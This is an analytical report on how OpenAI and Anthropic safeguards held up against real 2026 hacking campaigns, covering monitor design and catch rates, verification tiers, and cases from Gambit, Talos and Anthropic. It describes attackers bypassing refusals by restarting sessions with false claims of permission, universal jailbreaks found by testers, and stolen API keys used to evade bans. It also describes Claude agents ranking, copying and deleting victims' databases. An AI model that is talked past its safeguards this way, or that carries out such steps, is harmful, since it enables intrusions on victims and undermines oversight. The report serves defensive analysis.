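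OpenAI's February, April and August announcements of the access programme do not mention Mexico or Gambit. The disclosure may have influenced OpenAI's decisions, but there is no public evidence that it did.

OpenAI's threat reports don't provide the missing information. OpenAI published the February edition on 25 February, the same day as Bloomberg's story. In it, OpenAI notes that attackers may use different AI models at different points in their work, as happened in Mexico, but its example is a Chinese influence operation. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the June report, covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts that produced comments about American data centres and tariffs, so an intrusion would have been outside its scope.

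### How the monitor handles a request

OpenAI sorts security requests into three categories and trained GPT-5.3-Codex to respond differently to each. The model is meant to help fully with low-risk dual-use requests, which cover educational and ordinary professional work. It is meant to give partial answers to high-risk dual-use requests, which include complex exploitation and large-scale scanning, and to refuse harmful ones, which include stealing credentials or copying data from other people's systems.

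A separate monitor checks the conversation in two stages. A fast classifier flags content that concerns cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then sorts the flagged content into categories. OpenAI can then block or reroute the request, as it had described in December, or record a strike against the account. After further review, it can issue a warning, remove access to advanced hacking capabilities, or ban the account.

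OpenAI set the first stage to catch at least 90% of security-related content. It tested the second stage on difficult examples, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed.

| Second-stage test | Share of high-risk or harmful content caught | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About three in four flagged responses were therefore false positives. The rates in everyday use may be quite different, since OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases. OpenAI concedes that false positives create a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem that can delay detecting real attackers.

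The monitor adds up an account's risk over time, which is its most useful feature for a case like the Mexican hack. However, OpenAI designed it mainly for "frontier" operations, which the company distinguishes from conventional abuse such as phishing and basic malware. The Mexican campaign had features of both, since it used custom tools against known flaws. OpenAI also lists splitting a campaign into small, low-risk requests as an under-studied risk.

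### What testers found

OpenAI had testers attack the second-stage monitor before launch. One group spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which work across many prohibited requests, and found six complete and 14 partial ones. Another group spent 2,151 hours looking for content that the monitor should have blocked but didn't, and confirmed 132 examples.

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, were much faster, building a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, they got prohibited content for about 78% of the requests in a set OpenAI supplied.

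OpenAI decided not to delay the release over the jailbreaks its own testers found, and said it would fix them. Its broader defence is that anyone who gets past the model and the monitor still has to avoid account-level detection. That is reasonable, because 200 attempts should be easy to notice. But it depends on someone acting quickly once they are noticed, and the system card gives no figure for how long that takes.

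### Verification, and what unapproved users lose

*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the launch of OpenAI's verification programme on the same day the company released GPT-5.3-Codex. At first, any logged-in user could use the model's hacking abilities by default, and only those who often made high-risk requests had to verify their identity to keep that access.

OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and has tightened the requirements for individuals. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, individuals need a paid plan, an identity check, extra account security and a physical security key, a small device that confirms the owner is logging in. Existing members had until 1 October to comply. Organisations go through a separate review and may have to describe their security work. Approval takes effect only when an administrator or user switches Daybreak on. Members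 may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test.

OpenAI introduced the two approved tiers, Blue and Red, in August. The table combines OpenAI's current rules with results from a test in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) of how often models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits.

| | Not approved | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
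|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Not applicable | Individuals, organisations and governments | Businesses and other organisations |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval needed |
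| Advanced requests completed in August test | 1.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 2.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 95.0% (GPT-5.6-Cyber) |

Unapproved users can still get help with reviewing code, fixing flaws and planning defences. They lose access to the specialised models and most help with attacking a system, even one they own. The August figures also show that GPT-5.6 Sol's own training was blocking nearly all of the advanced requests. When Blue removed the separate filters around the model, it completed only half a percentage point more of them.

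OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for organisations, acknowledges that verification will not prevent all misuse. OpenAI has also apologised for a technical error in its verification process, after which it removed access from the affected individual accounts and told their owners to reapply. It does not say how many accounts were affected, or whether the error had let in anyone who should have failed the checks. Controls are tighter for GPT-6 Cyber, which accepts API requests only from internet addresses that the customer has registered, so a stolen key alone would not give access.

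### Complaints from defenders

Security workers have mostly complained that the safeguards stop them from doing their jobs. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's guide to OpenAI's coding agent, told users that a sudden slowdown or a warning about "possible cybersecurity risk" meant they had triggered the classifier. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) listed work that still triggered the classifier in August, including checking how a program stores its passwords and assessing a known flaw in a software component. In the worst cases, the system blocked the task entirely.

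Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders, even approved customers, were seeing high refusal rates from the leading companies' models. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier model for vetted defenders, completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test.

OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and presented GPT-5.6-Cyber, with its 95% completion rate, as the solution. The model helps organisations with Red access but does little for independent researchers, who can apply only for Blue. If a legitimate request is blocked, OpenAI advises users to narrow it, leave out unnecessary exploit details or contact support.

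### Different rules for chat, coding and the API

The safeguards also depend on the product. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, the model was not yet available through the API, so its new monitor did not cover API requests like those the Mexican attacker's program sent. By June, OpenAI was running extra checks on some requests in both the API and Codex and planned to add them to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* now covers all three products.

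| Product | What can happen to a flagged request | What can happen to the user |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI delays or withholds the answer | Warning, suspension or ban |
| Codex | OpenAI delays or withholds the answer, or uses a less capable model | Strikes, identity check, loss of advanced capabilities, suspension or ban |
| API | OpenAI delays or withholds the answer, or returns an error | Temporary loss of access to the model, for one end user or the whole organisation |

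OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for developers, explains that an API customer can lose access to a model once suspicious activity accumulates past a threshold. Customers who serve many people can label each end user's requests so that OpenAI can cut off one person instead of everybody. For customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, it also blocks individual requests, presumably because it has less history to review. The guide refers to a seven-day limit on access, which would interrupt an attacker but not necessarily end a campaign.

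### GPT-4.1 after the disclosure

OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February for reasons unrelated to the Mexican case becoming public. It had announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4.1 and several other old models from ChatGPT, and said that nothing would change in the API (OpenAI, 2026). The attacker's program could therefore have kept using GPT-4.1.

API customers can still use GPT-4.1. According to OpenAI's schedule of model retirements, the company gave notice on 14 October 2026 and will shut the model down on 14 January 2027, almost 11 months after Bloomberg's story. That is three months' notice, whereas OpenAI normally promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter notice, and GPT-4o has the same dates, so the schedule is weak evidence of a concern about GPT-4.1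 in particular.

The extra API safeguards apply to models that OpenAI rates High or Critical for hacking. The developer guide does not mention GPT-4.1, but OpenAI released that model ten months before it treated any model as High, so the new monitoring does not cover it unless OpenAI has since changed the rating without saying so. GPT-4.1 also predates GPT-5.2, the first model that OpenAI says it gave safety training specific to hacking. OpenAI's usage policies still applied to GPT-4.1, and the company could still ban accounts. Another OpenAI guide describes blocking individual API users after serious violations, but it refers to GPT-5 requests.

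Tying safeguards to a model's hacking ability makes sense if the main danger is a model that can break into systems by itself, but it works poorly when an attacker has already broken in and needs a cheap model to read the stolen data. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in its April announcement. It said that risk also depends on the user and that "safeguards cannot wait for a single future threshold", but its API rules still use such a threshold.

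The new monitor might well have caught the attacker if OpenAI had applied it to GPT-4.1. If only one in ten of the 2,597 reports Gambit counted was clearly harmful, for instance because it recommended which stolen password to use next, the monitor's two stages would have flagged about 200 of those 260 at the catch rates OpenAI published. The one-in-ten share is hypothetical, and OpenAI measured the rates on other material, but even a much less accurate monitor would have produced dozens of flags on one customer's traffic.

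OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, the model that the attacker used, in January. Until then, anyone with API access can still send it stolen server data. OpenAI recommends that GPT-4.1 customers move to GPT-6 Luna, one of the models that give fewer refusals only to approved Daybreak users.

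## April to September 2026: later intrusions as a test

Anthropic began blocking hacking requests in April 2026, but in late June an attacker was still using Claude Code to break into companies. Most attackers in the cases published since then used older or cheaper models than Anthropic's most heavily protected ones, so these cases are better evidence about the safeguards on those models than about the safeguards on the newest ones. The most useful exception is the case of an operator who attacked online retailers from July and, according to Gambit, used Claude Opus 4.6 after newer models refused.

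### Gambit's August reports

Gambit published two reports in August 2026, one on three unrelated attackers and one on a ransomware group called Aurora. It learned about all four through the attackers' security mistakes. SOC Prime's *AI Across the Cyber Intrusion Lifecycle* (2026) attributes the first three discoveries to errors that exposed the attackers' servers and AI conversations. Satter (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies*, that Aurora had also accidentally left a server open to the internet.

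The details below come from Satter, OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* and Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing*.

| Attacker | Dates in 2026 | AI product and model | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 8 April to 21 May | Cursor, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ten organisations targeted, at least seven breached |
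| Zerofot, which steals login credentials | 5 April to 23 May | OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code | 1,742 computers |
| Suspected affiliate of The Gentlemen, a ransomware service | Late June | Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Six organisations, plus two earlier compromises |
| Operator of RAGE, a tool for hijacking servers to mine cryptocurrency | Not stated | DeepSeek | Not stated |

Cursor, which SpaceX finished buying in August, is a coding tool that can run other companies' models. Aurora used Cursor's agent to carry out hundreds of malicious operations over 28 chat sessions. The group claimed at least 20 victims, but nobody has established how many of the attacks involved AI. Eyal Sela of Gambit estimated that the agent made the hackers 30 to 50% faster. Reuters could not determine how much it had contributed to the break-ins.

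Claude refused a handful of Aurora's requests. The hackers almost always got around the refusals by starting again and falsely claiming the work was legitimate. Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceX did not answer Satter's requests for comment, so it is unclear whether any of them had noticed the group or banned it.

Aurora's campaign is a weak test of the new safeguards. In June, Guru and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had introduced real-time blocking on its "most capable models", which probably did not include Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's February test, Sonnet 4.5 had relied heavily on Claude Code's added protections, and Cursor, a separate product, may not have had equivalent ones. Anthropic may also have had trouble identifying the group as a single user, because the group's requests would have arrived through Cursor alongside many other customers' requests.

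The Gentlemen case is a better test because it involved Anthropic's own product and a newer model, and took place about three weeks after Anthropic announced updated classifiers and probes. The victims included an Australian energy utility and companies in finance, food services and manufacturing.

At one victim, the operator asked which databases mattered most, and Claude ranked them. It then made compressed copies of two databases, sent one to the operator's machine and deleted that copy from the victim's server. Guru and colleagues had said the real-time safeguards blocked mass data theft. Either those safeguards did not yet cover Sonnet 4.6 or they did not detect the theft. Administrators back up databases every day, so the individual steps may have looked routine.

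Claude did stop once, after recognising that it was working on a live system whose owner had not clearly authorised the work. Four months after the Mexican campaign ended, the operator was still able to get past this refusal and make Claude comply by opening a new session and claiming to have permission.

Claude also caused damage that the operator probably did not intend. While trying to change the Australian utility's firewall settings, it uploaded an altered configuration that made the firewall unreachable. Help Net Security's report includes no comment from Anthropic about the case.

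### Codex in the later cases

In one of Gambit's August cases, Zerofot's operator used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to build a scanner that searched the internet for files exposed by mistake, extracted passwords and keys from them, and checked which ones worked. It collected 2,975 working credentials. The operator had falsely described the work as authorised so that Codex would not refuse.

This does not show whether OpenAI's February monitor failed. The published dates cover the collection of credentials, and the operator may have built the scanner earlier. Help Net Security also does not identify the model behind Codex. Companies use similar scanners to find their own leaked passwords, so OpenAI's systems might have allowed the request even if they had examined it.

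In *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, published by *TechRadar*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports that Claude and Codex did most of the work for a novice who breached 14 companies. The case suggests that an attacker did not need much skill to get useful help from either product.

The broadest evidence comes from Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco. It collected prompt records from attackers' computers, covering Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Google's Gemini. Biasini (2026) reports in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* that safeguards gave little protection on any of these platforms, and that most attackers needed only to claim that they had permission. One attacker abandoned a model that refused and completed the work with an uncensored one. Another met resistance only after the model had built the attack tools.

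Talos could study only attackers whose records it obtained, and its findings do not include a refusal rate for each product. Still, the findings make it unlikely that the problem was limited to Claude. Claude appears in more of the detailed cases than Codex, but that could reflect attackers' preferences, which servers researchers happened to find, or a difference in safeguards.

### The operator who went back to Opus 4.6

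In September, Gambit described a campaign against hundreds of online retailers that had begun by July and was still running. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) reports that the attacker launched 105 attack projects between 10 and 15 September alone and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. Gambit recovered the attacker's server and found card details stolen from two companies, including those of at least 600,000 unexpired cards.

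The operator coordinated the campaign through an agent running Opus 4.6 "after newer models refused its requests". This is the best public evidence that Anthropic's later safeguards obstructed a real attacker, but it is limited because Sela does not name the newer models, say how often the operator tried them, or distinguish a model's own refusal from a classifier block.

Opus 4.6, the model whose probes Anthropic had cited to Bloomberg in February, did worse. Over 260 sessions, the operator typed 1,951 prompts, nearly twice as many as the attacker in the Mexican hack. The probes may have flagged some of them, but they did not stop the operator from using the model to run a large criminal campaign.

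Blocking Opus 4.6 as well might not have ended the attacks. The operator used two Chinese models, GLM and DeepSeek, to search for weaknesses, and used DeepSeek for the automated break-ins. The scans were cheap, averaging $25.46 each according to the operator's own records. Without Claude, the operator would have had to find another model to coordinate the work, which would have been inconvenient but probably possible.

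The operator reached all these models through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many AI companies. As with Cursor, Anthropic would have had to identify one user among an intermediary's customers. Gambit contacted many of the victims and worked with partners to take down the attacker's servers. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic or OpenRouter cut off the operator's access.

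### The hacking cases Anthropic found

The main hacking cases in Anthropic's September report are at least as serious as those Gambit found.

| Group | How it got access to Claude | Targets and known damage |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Its own accounts, then keys stolen from victims | Multiple companies, including a software provider through which it took data from about 200 customers |
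| GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking hacktivist | Stolen keys, for a month | 42 political parties, media outlets and other targets, at least 14 of them breached |
| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | Its own keys, then keys stolen from an AI vendor | Hotel booking and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies attacked in four days |
| GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group | Not stated | More than 20 organisations, with over 300,000 identity records stolen from one government authority |
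| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators | Accounts that Anthropic later banned | About 50 organisations, including a government agency from which it took citizens' records |

Anthropic says its threat intelligence team identified these operations, but does not explain what first alerted the team. It dates the hacktivist's campaign to spring 2026, but for most of the others it gives only the report's overall nine-month period. It says the cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, but does not specify which model each group used. Readers therefore can't match a particular attack to the safeguards in force at the time.

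Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence where appropriate. It banned accounts linked to GTG-50014 and GTG-10007, and worked with the authorities and victims in the ShinyHunters case. The report includes technical indicators, which Martin contrasts with OpenAI's less detailed threat reporting. Anthropic had left such indicators out of its GTG-1002 disclosure.

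Detection often came too late for the victims. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another breach took hours from first access to bulk theft. Even detection as fast as in the GTG-1002 case would not have helped a company that lost its data within hours, and only a safeguard that works during the conversation could have.

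### Why stolen access weakens bans

Several of these groups could use the model without their own accounts, because anyone who steals a customer's API key can use it in that customer's name and at their expense. ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys during their break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The hacktivist collected keys that companies had exposed by mistake and rotated between those keys.

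A ban is much less effective against this kind of attacker. The provider sees a paying customer with an ordinary history, and the malicious requests arrive mixed with the customer's real work. Once the provider notices, it can disable the key, but this interrupts an innocent customer's business, and the attacker loses only one key. An attacker who used ten keys in turn could keep working for a month if the provider needed three days to detect and disable each one. Using all ten at once would make each key's share of the activity smaller and harder to notice.

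Stolen access also undermines identity checks, because the attacker benefits from checks the real customer passed. The damage is worse if the customer is exempt from some safeguards. Anthropic's October decision to phase out API keys for some approved defenders addresses this risk, but only for customers in that programme.

Criminals can buy access without stealing it themselves. Anthropic describes brokers who sell stolen keys and login sessions to unauthorised resellers. The resellers replace these keys and sessions as they stop working. One group, GTG-50021, offered discounted access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. In a similar scheme, malicious software stayed on the victim's computer and collected new credentials whenever the old ones stopped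 working.

The credentials in Zerofot's haul included some for Anthropic and OpenAI. Falcon Internet, a website that covered Gambit's findings, says the operator sold access to AI services through resale gateways. If so, Claude Code and Codex helped build a tool that supplied other people with stolen access to AI models.

Refusals, classifiers and probes still work when an attacker has a stolen key, because they examine the request, not the customer's identity. Account review can also help if it compares a key's recent activity with its owner's usual work. For example, a retailer's customer service software has no obvious reason to start searching another company's network for passwords. But the comparison takes time, and the owner may be a security company whose normal requests look much like an attacker's.

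### No hacking cases with Fable or Mythos

Anthropic reports that none of its hacking cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos-class models, and cites the safeguards on those models as an explanation. The retail campaign gives this explanation some support, since newer models refused requests from its operator. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. This suggests that at least one attacker wanted a stronger model and that Anthropic's access restrictions worked.

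But the public could use Fable for only about ten weeks of the nine months the report covers, because Anthropic released it in June and soon suspended it until July. The hacktivist's spring campaign and the parts of the Aurora and Zerofot campaigns that Gambit documented took place before the release. The Gentlemen affiliate attacked in late June, when Fable was suspended, so none of these attackers could have chosen it.

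Attackers may also have had little reason to use Fable. The attacks in Anthropic's report relied on familiar methods, for which Haiku, Sonnet and Opus were evidently good enough. An attacker who expects Fable to refuse has another reason to choose something else. In that case the safeguards have worked in the sense that they kept the attacker from using the strongest model, but the victims may be no better off.

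Five cases are also too few to support a firm conclusion. If one in five attackers had used Fable throughout the period, five cases picked at random would still include no Fable users about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But Anthropic chose the most notable cases, and a serious attack using its most capable public model would have been very notable. The absence of one therefore suggests that Anthropic had not found any, which makes these five cases more informative than a random sample of the same size.

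Anthropic could still have missed some cases. An attacker who got past Fable's filters with harmless-looking requests would be among the hardest to detect afterwards, especially if they used a stolen key. Gambit's cases show that people outside Anthropic can discover serious misuse of Claude. None of them seems to appear in the September report, which also omits the Mexican case. Their absence doesn't prove Anthropic missed them, because the report includes only selected cases and the retail campaign continued after the period it covers.

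There is no public evidence of a successful hacking campaign that used Fable. Two months of availability is a short time in which to find one, and that probably explains much of the lack of evidence. Attackers' preference for models that were easier to use explains some of the rest, and Fable's safeguards probably contributed to that preference.

### Why the known cases give no success rate

Calculating how often the safeguards work requires knowing how many attackers tried to misuse a model and how many the safeguards stopped. The published cases don't include either number. Attackers who give up after a refusal leave no victim and are rarely reported, and those who succeed and secure the server properly may never be found.

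A count of known cases can be a misleading measure of how well safeguards work. Suppose that 1,000 attackers try to misuse a model in one year, the safeguards stop half of them, and researchers discover 2% of the 500 who succeed. The public learns of ten cases. The next year, improved safeguards stop 90% of attackers, but 5,000 try, so 500 succeed again. If researchers still discover 2% of them, the public learns of another ten cases. If researchers had also become twice as good at finding exposed servers, the public would have learned of twenty.

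The known cases are not a representative sample either. Gambit and Talos find attackers who leave records, and these attackers may be less skilled than the rest. Anthropic selects unusual cases for its reports, and Guru and colleagues studied only a subset of the accounts Anthropic had banned, without giving the total.

The Gentlemen affiliate's stolen database is good evidence that Anthropic's protections did not reliably stop data theft through Claude Code in June, although a single case can't show how often they failed.

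Companies also influence the count by deciding what to publish. David Agranovich, who works on security at Google and founded Meta's threat-disruption team, pointed out that the public knew about the cases in Anthropic's September report only because Anthropic had investigated them. Martin reported that he also warned that, without incentives or a legal requirement, companies would stop sharing such findings. A company that looks harder for misuse and publishes what it finds can therefore appear to have a worse problem than one that doesn't.
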